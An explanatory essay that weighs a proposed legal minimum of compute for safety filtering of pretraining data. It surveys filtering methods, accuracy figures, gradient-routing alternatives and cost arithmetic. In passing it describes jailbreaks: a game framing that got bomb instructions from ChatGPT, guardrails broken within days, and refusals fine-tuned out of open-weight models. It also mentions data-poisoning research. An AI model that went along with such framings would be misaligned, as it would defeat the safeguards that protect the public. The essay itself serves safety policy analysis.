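# Requiring AI developers to spend compute on filtering pretraining data: what it could achieve and whether it could be verified

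## What is being proposed, and what a reader needs to know first

Data filtering means finding and removing selected material from text before training a language model on it. Developers have long filtered for quality, removing duplicates, spam and pornography. More recently, researchers have filtered for safety, reasoning that a model trained on data without instructions for making a nerve agent will be of little help to someone who wants to make one. A few writers want the law to require filtering for safety.

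Compute is the amount of calculation a task takes. A minimum-compute rule would require a developer to spend at least a set amount of it on filtering pretraining data, for instance an amount equal to 1% of the compute used to train the model. Nobody has enacted such a rule, and no bill or paper published by early December 2026 appears to specify an amount. Some proposals would make filtering itself compulsory, and they are based on a view of how models acquire knowledge.

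### How a model acquires what it knows

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word. How the function calculates these probabilities depends on numbers called parameters, or weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the predictions.

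Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, gives the weights their values. Developers collect and clean a corpus, most of it text from across the internet, and software feeds it through the model piece by piece. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The software compares these with the token that follows and shifts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. Training thus reduces the loss, which is the average of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the corpus, where x_t is the token at position t. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a "base model" with a broad stock of information.

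That formula does not refer to subject matter. To predict the next word in a bread recipe, the weights have to encode something about flour and yeast, just as they have to encode something about growth media to predict the next word in a protocol for culturing a dangerous bacterium. Both kinds of knowledge lower the loss, so training stores both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats pretraining as the key stage in which a model's core knowledge forms. Pretraining is also often the stage that takes the most data and computation.

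The unit for that calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, would then be the car's speed. Large training runs use so many operations that engineers write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^26 FLOP, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

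### Why later safeguards leave the knowledge in place

A base model will continue a bomb-making manual as readily as any other text, so developers train it further before release. They use fine-tuning, which trains the model on a smaller set of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks approve of. Developers can use either method to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Many also add separate filters that block suspicious prompts or answers.

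These safeguards all govern what a model outputs. Refusal training rewards certain replies to certain prompts, and a fairly small change in the weights can produce those replies while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. Jailbreaks are evidence of this. If a rephrased request gets instructions out of a model that had refused to give them, and the model did not work them out afresh, then its weights already contained them. Such failures are still common. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the guardrails Anthropic had put on its Fable 5 model to prevent help with cyberattacks lasted only days. Safeguards are even easier to remove from an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run and alter it. A user can leave out the surrounding filters and fine-tune the refusals away.

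The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the large AI developers, makes the same distinction in a brief on the misuse of AI in biology. Capability limitation, as the brief calls it, includes data filtering and keeps a model from having harmful knowledge or abilities at all. Behavioural alignment tries to stop anyone from drawing out abilities that the model has.

Removing the knowledge may not always be the better course. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concedes that for dual-use information, which has both good and bad uses, people really care about the behaviour that reaches the user. Removing the underlying ability is an imprecise way to control that behaviour, since the vaccine researcher loses the ability along with the terrorist. The paper still favours filtering as the safer option while robust safeguards applied after pretraining are lacking. Much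 of the case for filtering depends on that condition, and would be lost if somebody devised a refusal that users could not undo.

### The vocabulary of filtering

A corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents or more, too many for people to read, so developers rely on two tools to filter it. A blocklist is a list of words that flag any document containing them, which a computer can check by text search. A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that scores how likely a text is to belong to the unwanted category. The two work well in sequence. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment in keeping knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of open-weight models, sent a document to a classifier only if it contained at least two words from a blocklist.

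Every filter makes mistakes, which researchers measure with precision and recall. Precision is the share of the removed material that was unwanted, and recall is the share of the unwanted material that was removed. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 1,000 on making pathogens, and a filter removes 2,000 documents, of which 900 are on that subject. Its recall is 90 per cent, but its precision is only 45 per cent because it also removed 1,100 harmless documents. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.6 in this example. Removing more documents could raise the filter's recall, but would usually lower its precision.

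In this research, the forget domain is the subject that a model is meant not to learn, and the retain domain is the set of subjects in which it should stay as capable as before. For safety work, the forget domain is most often some part of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) or of offensive computer security. Some researchers hope that filtering can also shape dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in some way, such as deceiving, rather than knowledge or skills. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mentions the possibility of removing some of the stories about misaligned machines that a model might imitate.

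Developers' voluntary filtering is sometimes more modest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the pretraining corpus, and leaves filters for specific harms to the future.

### Proposals to make filtering compulsory

The simplest argument for a legal duty comes from a forum post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*. Its author, who has a background in cybersecurity, would keep knowledge needed for cyberattacks out of the most advanced models, including particular vulnerabilities, techniques for exploiting them, and attackers' tools. The proposal would also exclude the narrow parts of biology that bear on making lethal pathogens.

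The author argues that such text would be easy to filter out and that little would be lost. A small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier, could spot it. The subject is self-contained, so removing it should have little effect on the model's other abilities. Models also need a great many examples to learn a skill, so a filter could miss some documents and still largely prevent the model from learning this one. Few legitimate users want the material, and those who do, such as the testers companies hire to attack their own systems, could train narrow models on it. The author concludes that such an easy measure would make a good "test case for regulation" of training data, from which policymakers could move on to harder measures.

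Filtering would force a criminal to train an advanced model of their own, or to obtain a model's weights and fine-tune them, and either takes money and skill. A model that pursued aims its developers never intended would also lack the hacking skills to act on them. It might still look the techniques up or invent them, but the post's author expected those abilities to come late enough for filtering to buy time for safety research. That expectation no longer holds for looking techniques up, because Bengio and colleagues now list web access among the ordinary components of a finished AI system. The author explicitly does not claim that filtering bears directly on the alignment problem or significantly reduces the risk from superintelligence.

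A commenter objected that a model ignorant of security will write insecure code, and that users in a hurry will put the code on the internet despite any warnings. The author replied that writing safe code and attacking code require different knowledge. A programmer has to know the common bugs and how to avoid them, and that material could stay. Most programmers never deal with methods of exploitation, or with the defences that compilers and operating systems apply automatically. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the proposal more complicated. The line between the forget domain and the retain domain now divides a single subject, and many documents that explain a bug in order to warn against it also explain how to exploit it.

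*Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (2025), an essay in the magazine *Noema* by Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, proposes a different kind of filter called "datarails", a legal list of information that developers may not put into a training set. The list would begin with behavioural economics and neuroscience, including research on framing effects (how the presentation of a choice sways the decision), on loss aversion, anchoring and herd behaviour, and on how rewards, punishments and time pressure act on the brain. Skladany fears that companies and governments will use models with this knowledge to manipulate consumers and voters.

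The essay argues for regulating inputs partly because guardrails are weak. It cites a hacker who reportedly got bomb-making instructions out of ChatGPT by proposing a game in which the safeguards did not apply, and it argues that programmers cannot foresee every such trick. Manipulation is a further reason for this approach, and I think it is as strong as any, because the bad output may be impossible to recognise. A bomb recipe is easy to recognise, but no output filter is likely to catch a small slant in the advice a chatbot gives over many months.

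A model more or less has to have read exploit code to write it, but it can learn persuasion from novels, advertisements and ordinary conversation. Skladany grants that a model might work out human weaknesses from the way people communicate, but argues that this future possibility is no excuse for doing nothing now.

In a 2024 paper on data governance, revised in 2025, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur include mandatory filtering in a wider scheme. They describe 15 mechanisms targeting the people and companies that handle training data, and single out five as underexplored. One of the five is automated filtering of malicious content, which would cover data for both pretraining and later training. Government agencies would set the criteria and auditors would check the result. The three researchers concede that this would be costly and suggest partnership as an alternative to a mandate.

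The proposals differ on how burdensome filtering would be. Skladany thinks it is clearly easier for a company to remove information from a dataset it built itself than to police what hundreds of millions of people upload to social media. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is less optimistic, warning that experiments in curating pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced by openparliament.ca, Nestor Maslej of Stanford University said that legislators can mandate filtering but warned of a "filtration tax", meaning that a model trained on filtered data may perform worse because models usually do better with more data. Maslej presented mandatory filtering as an option with trade-offs for business and did not press for it.

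The compute a filter uses is separate from the ability a model loses through filtering, and either can be large while the other is small. A crude blocklist, for example, takes almost no compute to run but may severely weaken the model in a useful subject. A minimum-compute rule would set a lower limit on the compute used but would not directly control the loss of ability.

Skladany makes the most detailed proposals for enforcement. Developers would have to verify that they had left out the forbidden material, document how they had done so, and disclose a random sample of their training data. Governments could try to jailbreak the finished model to see whether it had any of the banned knowledge, and could pay bounties to outside hackers who succeeded.

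The essay cites China's Great Firewall, which blocks discussion of subjects such as Tiananmen Square, as evidence that scrubbing on this scale is possible. The parallel is loose because the Firewall acts on internet traffic. *Position* (2026), which argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit, offers a closer one. Citing reporting in the *Financial Times*, it describes Chinese AI companies that filter out "problematic" information and compile sets of keywords as a first step in censoring their models. This precedent supports Skladany on feasibility, but it also shows what a government could do with a legal list of forbidden subjects. *Position* presents it as partly reassuring that only well-resourced actors with access to the whole training process can misuse filtering in this way. A government that could dictate filtering criteria to every developer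 would not need such resources of its own.

### From a duty to filter to a duty to spend

None of these writers specifies how much compute developers must spend on filtering. The minimum-compute rule is best understood as a combination of two existing ideas, mandatory filtering and the demand that developers devote a fixed share of their resources to safety.

Adding a compute requirement to a duty to filter is attractive because the duty alone is easy to satisfy in name only. A developer could search the corpus for ten words, delete what turned up, and truthfully report that it had filtered. One might hope that an amount of compute would be harder to fake. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes training compute as a good target for regulation partly because it is objective and quantifiable, developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards.

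Those advantages may not all carry over to filtering. Suppose the law set the minimum at one per cent of training compute. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would then have to use at least 10^24 FLOP for filtering. It could meet that requirement by running a large, accurate classifier over every document, or by running a poor one many times.

A minimum-compute rule sets how much compute a developer must spend. It differs from the compute thresholds found in AI law, which determine who is regulated. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, contained a threshold, and so does the European Union's AI Act. According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, legislators narrowed California's SB 53 by excluding models below its threshold. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic called on Congress in 2026 to require independent safety testing of models trained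 with more than 10^25 FLOP. That figure helps determine which models would be tested, but not how much a developer must spend on testing, filtering or anything else. A law could use both, with a threshold to identify the developers covered and a minimum to set how much compute they must spend.

Most proposals still do not include a spending floor. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill dated 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers and would ban the most dangerous ones, according to its published summary.

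The methods regulators and researchers now use to count compute would be of limited help in enforcing a minimum for filtering. Estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pretraining run. The EU's AI Act also counts compute used for activities such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, but only if they are intended to enhance a model's capabilities, whereas filtering out knowledge of pathogens is intended to reduce them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would exclude work that developers undertake only to reduce risks to society. This makes sense when a compute threshold determines which models are regulated, because counting safety work could push a model over the threshold. A minimum-compute rule, however, would have to measure that excluded work. It would also have to separate safety filtering from the quality filtering that developers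 already do, or they might meet the minimum without changing anything.

Whether such a rule is worth having depends on three questions. Does using more compute improve filtering, or do the gains stop so early that a legal minimum would make no difference? Does good filtering produce a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge or disposition, and does the model still lack it after people try to restore it? Could an inspector verify either the compute used or the result?

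## How pretraining data are filtered

Spending more compute on filtering helps only if some step of the process can use it. This section therefore follows one filter from beginning to end, the one used in *Deep Ignorance*, because its research team described each step in detail and released the code. By 2025, several commercial developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but according to the first version of *Deep Ignorance*, none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it or how well it worked.

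The team trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from a web corpus of about 410 million documents. The last 50 billion were used for "annealing", a final stage of pretraining on better and more specialised text. Half of those tokens came from web pages, and the rest came from scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, and questions with answers.

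### Defining the category and collecting examples

The first step is to decide what to remove. The team used a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge, which it called biothreat proxy knowledge. It took the definition from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by subject experts. The test covers six topics, including dual-use virology, the enhancement of potential pandemic pathogens, and bioterrorism. One question asks what attributes an agent must have to be effective in a bioterrorist attack.

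Because of this choice, a document that would help a weapons maker but resembles none of the six topics falls outside the category, and spending more compute on applying the definition will not find it.

The second step is to collect labelled examples. WMDP-Bio comes with 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology, all from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Web pages convey the same facts in lecture notes, news articles and exam questions, so a classifier trained only on papers might miss them. The team tried to prevent this in three ways:

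- A small language model rewrote each proxy paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. It did the same for a sample of the general biology papers.
- Texts on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law served as extra examples of what to keep.
- A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged about 75,000 web pages and labelled each one as proxy knowledge or not.

After setting some documents aside for testing, the team had 198,184 with which to train the classifier.

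### The blocklist, the classifier and the replacement text

Running even a small classifier over 410 million documents takes a lot of computation, so a blocklist screens them first. To build it, the team used Llama 3.3 70B to extract scientific terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers and check whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. They then dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178. Some of these are specific, such as "filoviruses" and "canarypox virus", but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", appear in plenty of harmless writing.

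Of the pretraining documents, 91.58% contained fewer than two of these terms and passed straight into the training corpus. The other 8.42%, or roughly 35 million documents, could then go to the classifier, a fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large model. The classifier can process 8,192 tokens at once, so the software splits longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores too high.

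The team combined the two tools in different ways. The "strong filter" uses only the blocklist and removes everything it flags in both stages of training. The "weak filter" does the same for the first 500 billion tokens but adds the classifier for the annealing stage, where it reduces the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The team also trained models with the classifier applied throughout, which used less than 1% of training compute.

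In this design, the classifier runs only on documents the blocklist has flagged. It can restore those documents, but it cannot find harmful ones the blocklist missed among the 92% that passed. The compute spent on the classifier can therefore improve the filter's precision but not its recall.

The last step is to replace the removed documents. In the weak filter's annealing stage, the replacements were documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same. Otherwise, the filtered model would have seen less science of every kind, which might have explained a low score on a biology test.

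### Choosing a threshold

Someone has to choose a threshold, and the filter removes every document that scores above it. Suppose a classifier scores ten documents, four of them unwanted. The unwanted ones score 0.97, 0.91, 0.62 and 0.08. The last scores low because it is a rambling lecture transcript unlike any of the training examples. The six harmless ones score 0.74, 0.33, 0.20, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01.

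| Threshold | Documents removed | Unwanted ones among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 100% | 0.73 |

The middle row has the highest F1 score. A developer worried about pathogens would probably prefer the bottom one, because catching the transcript matters more than keeping three harmless documents. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a better classifier, one that gives the transcript a higher score.

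*Deep Ignorance* set its threshold at 0.0105, so it removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% chance of being unwanted. This removed about 5% of the annealing documents. At a threshold of 0.5, the same classifier removed 2.02% of the annealing documents and 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

### How accurate was the filter?

*Deep Ignorance* reports a precision of 44.02% and a recall of 98.21% for its keyword blocklist alone, and added a classifier to reduce the false alarms. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, argue that filters of this kind are too crude, but they attribute the blocklist's figures to the classifier. They write that the "hazardous biology classifier" reached only 44% precision at 98% recall, and that developers using it would lose over 8% of their training data.

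Neither number is a good guide to performance on the web, either. Precision depends on how common the unwanted material is, and about 36% of the documents in the test set were unwanted, far more than in any web corpus. On the scientific papers and their rewritten versions, the blocklist's precision was 58%. It fell to 44% when the team added web pages that Llama had labelled. The blocklist had already flagged all of those pages, so every harmless one counted as a false positive.

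Llama's labels allow a more direct estimate. Llama labelled 8,538 of 74,865 flagged web pages, or 11.4%, as containing proxy knowledge. If the labels were right and the sample was typical, about 31 million of the 35 million documents that the strong filter removed from the pretraining corpus were harmless. The strong filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and 11.4% of that is 0.96%. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed a similar share, 0.94%. The match is only weak evidence for the estimate, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

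The recall figure has the opposite problem, because web pages that the blocklist missed never entered the test set. The 98% describes recall on scientific papers and machine-made variations on them, and nobody knows the blocklist's recall on ordinary web pages. Labelling enough of the training corpus to measure accuracy on it would have been too difficult, so the team inferred that recall was high enough from the filtered models' poor scores on WMDP-Bio. Those scores are reasonable evidence about the topics in the test, but weaker evidence about other topics.

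The first version of *Deep Ignorance* includes a random sample of documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing data. Many are papers on virology or public health. Others are an encyclopaedia entry on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19, a news item on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a programmer's question about protecting .NET code from reverse engineering, and a French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring. Both the blocklist and the classifier had flagged these documents, so the classifier, with a threshold near 1%, made mistakes too. The team acknowledged that its false-positive rates were probably high.

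### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter must keep or discard each document as a whole. An article on hydroponic farming may contain one sentence about food-borne bacteria, and the filter must either discard the entire article or keep that sentence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, filters individual tokens instead. Part of the motivation is that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. Models can evidently learn from short passages inside unrelated documents.

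Rathi and Radford tried to keep a model from learning medicine while preserving its knowledge of neighbouring subjects, especially biology. They needed a label for every token, which is much harder to get than a label for every document. They obtained these labels using a sparse autoencoder, a tool for interpreting what happens inside a language model.

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a vector x, a list of numbers that seldom mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild x as a sum of entries from a large dictionary. Its training minimises ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt vector, plus a penalty for using many entries at once. The penalty leaves only a few entries active for any one token, and an active entry often corresponds to a recognisable subject. Researchers call these entries features or latents.

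The procedure used a published autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B. One language model wrote a short description of each latent, and another decided whether the description was medical. Rathi and Radford discarded unreliable descriptions, which left 600 medical latents. They labelled a token as medical if the activations of at least two of these latents were four standard deviations above their average. They required two because some latents were too broad and responded to any mention of health.

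They then also labelled a token as medical if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one medical latent, and repeated this until no labels changed. The aim was to catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", where the first pass might have caught only "catheter".

Running a model with 9 billion parameters over an entire corpus would take far too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the autoencoder only to label training examples for a classifier that needs less. They sampled 8.2 million tokens from 128,000 documents, half of them medical. The word "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program, and the words that show which is meant may come before or after it. They therefore trained two small language models, one running left to right and the other right to left, and fitted a linear classifier to their combined internal vectors.

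A pair of models with 61 million parameters each reached an F1 score of 0.880 on held-out web documents, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. Scaling up the pair raised its score to 0.894. A classifier for whole documents scored 0.941, but this result is hard to compare with the others because correctly removing a document can still discard hundreds of harmless tokens.

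A developer can handle a token flagged by the classifier in two ways. Ordinary training averages the loss over every position in the text. *Loss masking* leaves the positions of flagged tokens out of that average, so the model isn't trained to predict them. The tokens stay in the text, and the model still uses them to predict the words that follow. In "she had to insert the catheter again before the train left", the model isn't trained to predict "catheter", but it uses the word as context when predicting "again".

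The second method, which the paper calls *removal*, also replaces each flagged token with a blank placeholder. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still form some internal representation of catheters because this helps it predict the surrounding words. Replacement prevents that but leaves gaps in the sentences. Its effect also seems harder to undo. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took roughly four times as much fine-tuning text after replacement as after masking.

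To compare filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents, Rathi and Radford trained a series of 521-million-parameter models, varying the threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Among models with the same loss on medical text, those trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering, so they had kept more of their ability in a related subject.

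### Why labels are the weak point

The quality of the labelled examples limits how well all these filters work. *Deep Ignorance* used experts to label its scientific papers and Llama to label its web pages. Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using an autoencoder, which two language models interpreted, and chose the cut-offs mostly by inspection.

A more basic problem is that the labels mark text about the forget domain, whereas a developer wants to remove text that makes a model better at it. Some passages that aren't about medicine may still improve a model's grasp of the subject, and a subject classifier will leave them in.

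*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested how much errors matter by flipping the classifier's decisions at random and training new models on the resulting data. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases did less additional damage. This suggests that the last few points of accuracy improve filtering the most, which supports having developers spend more on their classifiers.

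The study also found ways to cope with inaccurate labels. A developer can lower the threshold until the filter catches nearly all the text in the forget domain, accept the loss of much harmless text, and train a larger model on what remains. Enough harmless text survives because there is so much more of it than text in the forget domain, although the model performs worse on all subjects. When a weak model supplied the labels, a stronger token classifier trained on them became more accurate than the weak model, while document classifiers did not improve in this way. Labelling whole sentences or documents and applying each label to every token inside worked almost as well as using the autoencoder.

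In these experiments, the models that labelled the data were far more capable than the models being trained. A leading developer would lack this advantage when training a frontier model, because there is no far more capable model to supply the labels. This may not matter for a paper on smallpox, which a weaker model can recognise by its subject, but it probably matters more for text whose usefulness only an expert would notice.

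Shilov and colleagues also worry that because larger models learn more from each example, a few documents missed by the filter might be enough to teach them a dangerous skill. They cite research on data poisoning, which found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. The comparison is imperfect because attackers design those documents to have an effect. Rathi and Radford, who studied ordinary text, found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they tested no model above 1.8 billion parameters and accept that the trend could reverse.

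### Steering unwanted knowledge into removable parameters

A developer who can't label the data perfectly might instead train on all of it and control which weights store the unwanted knowledge. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed this method, called gradient routing, in 2024. The gradient is the set of adjustments that a training step makes to the weights. Normally every text adjusts every weight, so knowledge spreads throughout the model. Gradient routing lets texts on the forget domain adjust only a reserved group of weights, which the developer deletes after training.

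Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. Most language models are stacks of similar blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. In their largest experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in every block. Training then treated each text according to its label:

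- For a text labelled as unwanted, the whole model made its predictions, but the software set the adjustments to all unreserved weights to zero.
- For a text confidently labelled as harmless, the software switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- For everything else, training proceeded as usual.

The third group makes the method tolerant of classifier errors, because it includes the unwanted texts that the classifier missed. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, they contribute most to predicting such texts and so receive most of the adjustments. Researchers call this effect absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured the adjustments directly and found that unlabelled texts from the forget domain mainly changed the reserved weights.

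Their first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain and a model of 64 million parameters. When they deliberately left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data.

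The second test was closer to real conditions. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives their results as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means ordinary training on unfiltered data would have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

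| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filters' penalties are negative because the compute they saved was used to train the filtered models on more text about other subjects. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology and kept much more of those sciences, so with ordinary labelling errors the case for masking is less clear than the Spanish experiment suggests. In a further analysis of the bilingual stories, masking's advantage was greatest when the classifier caught only 40% to 80% of the unwanted text, and disappeared when the classifier caught all of it.

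The removal was about as durable as filtering. Restoring the lost biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology text, the same number as after strict filtering. It took 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after a leading method for erasing knowledge from a trained model.

All these models are tiny by current standards and too small to test for dangerous abilities, so Shilov and colleagues measured only the loss on text. With this method, the developer finds the unwanted text, as a filter would, and then trains on it. A law that required developers to remove such text would therefore rule out the method, even where it worked better than filtering.

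*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to give different groups of users access to different knowledge. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need virology knowledge that the public should not have. With filtering, a developer would have to train a separate model for each group. The paper's method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), aims to produce all these models in one training run.

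GRAM adds a small extra MLP, or module, for each sensitive subject alongside the main one in every block. The output of this part of the block is h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in), where h_in is the input, E_i is the i-th module, and m_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The main module is always on. Training on a virology text switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). During some of the training on general text, a random extra module is also on, so that the main model works with or without it. After training, the developer runs the model for each group of users with only the modules that group is allowed to use.

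The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus 160 million on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM closely matched filtering in what the models kept and what they lost, and it needed one training run instead of five. A simpler method, which trained a model on general text alone and then fine-tuned a small add-on for each subject, did about as well. GRAM did better when users needed several subjects at once, because the add-ons interfered with one another.

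GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training data. They measured how much a model retained of a subject that was meant to be removed by the share of normal training compute that would produce the same loss, so a score of 1 means nothing was removed. The score was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. That is a large improvement, but a model that scores 0.60 is still far from ignorant of the subject. Some of what remains is general skill with language, which helps a model predict text on any subject. Roland and colleagues attribute the improvement to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

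In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods removed more knowledge of the targeted subjects as the models grew. However, the results for the two largest sizes each come from a single training run, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model gave an anomalous result for the subject it was meant to keep. The durability test was also mild, because Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing subjects with about half a million tokens of fine-tuning text per subject, whereas *Deep Ignorance* used about 305 million.

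GRAM would complicate the training of a commercial model, and Roland and colleagues expect that some developers would rather not use it. They doubt that any method can cleanly separate a dangerous subject from a useful one that overlaps heavily with it. They also do not know whether later stages of training, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, would reinforce the modules' separation or gradually undo it.

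## What filtering costs, and what a minimum-compute rule would buy

Filtering a corpus takes far less compute than training a model on it, and the gap widens as models grow. For a very large model, a legal requirement to use at least 1% of training compute on filtering would allow much more scanning than the published filters needed. However, more scanning does not guarantee a better filter, and some of the work that would improve one uses very few FLOP.

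### The arithmetic

When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so reading costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training must also calculate how to adjust every parameter, which costs about 4 more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. A classifier only reads. If it has C parameters and scans S tokens once, the scan takes about 2 × C × S FLOP. As a share of training compute, filtering costs

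2CS ÷ 6ND = CS ÷ 3ND.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 20 trillion tokens implies a model with about 830 billion parameters. One per cent of the run's compute is 10^24 FLOP, or 5 × 10^10 FLOP per token, which is enough to run a classifier with 25 billion parameters on the whole dataset. ModernBERT-Large, the classifier used in *Deep Ignorance*, has 395 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many.

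If the developer scans exactly the text it trains on, S and D cancel and the share is C ÷ 3N. Running a classifier 3% as large as the model then takes 1% as much compute as training, and running one as large as the model takes a third as much. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, 1% is enough to run a classifier with about 207 million parameters, roughly half the size of ModernBERT-Large. A small developer might therefore have to exceed the minimum percentage to run an ordinary classifier over its whole corpus, while a frontier developer could run the same classifier with a tiny fraction of that percentage.

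A developer can also scan much more text than it trains on. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that a standard set of quality filters keeps about 2% of a 240-trillion-token pool from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A developer who looks for dangerous text after those filters have run has about a fiftieth as much to scan as one who looks before. In the example above, scanning a raw corpus of 200 trillion tokens would reduce the largest classifier the compute budget allows from 25 billion parameters to 2.5 billion. If each of five categories also needed its own pass, the limit would fall to 500 million.

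Separate passes are often unnecessary. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset from the company Essential AI, has labels in 12 categories, such as subject, page type and difficulty, which one classifier assigned in a single pass. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models that label a document on 18 properties at once, including whether its content is safe.

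Mohri and colleagues also give a reason to expect larger scans in future. In experiments on small samples of Common Crawl, large enough models trained for long enough did better on unfiltered text than on the output of any of five quality filters. If developers respond by dropping their quality filters, safety filters will have far more text to scan. However, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full pool of 240 trillion tokens will overtake training on one standard filtered version only at around 10^30 FLOP. One per cent of that compute would be enough for a classifier with about 20 trillion parameters to read the whole pool, so the filtering budget would easily cover the larger corpus.

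The share also falls if a developer short of text trains on the same documents several times, which increases D but not S. It falls further if the developer uses the same labels for more than one model. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that annotating a pretraining corpus took about three days on eight H100 chips, and that this compute stays the same whatever the size of the models later trained on the corpus.

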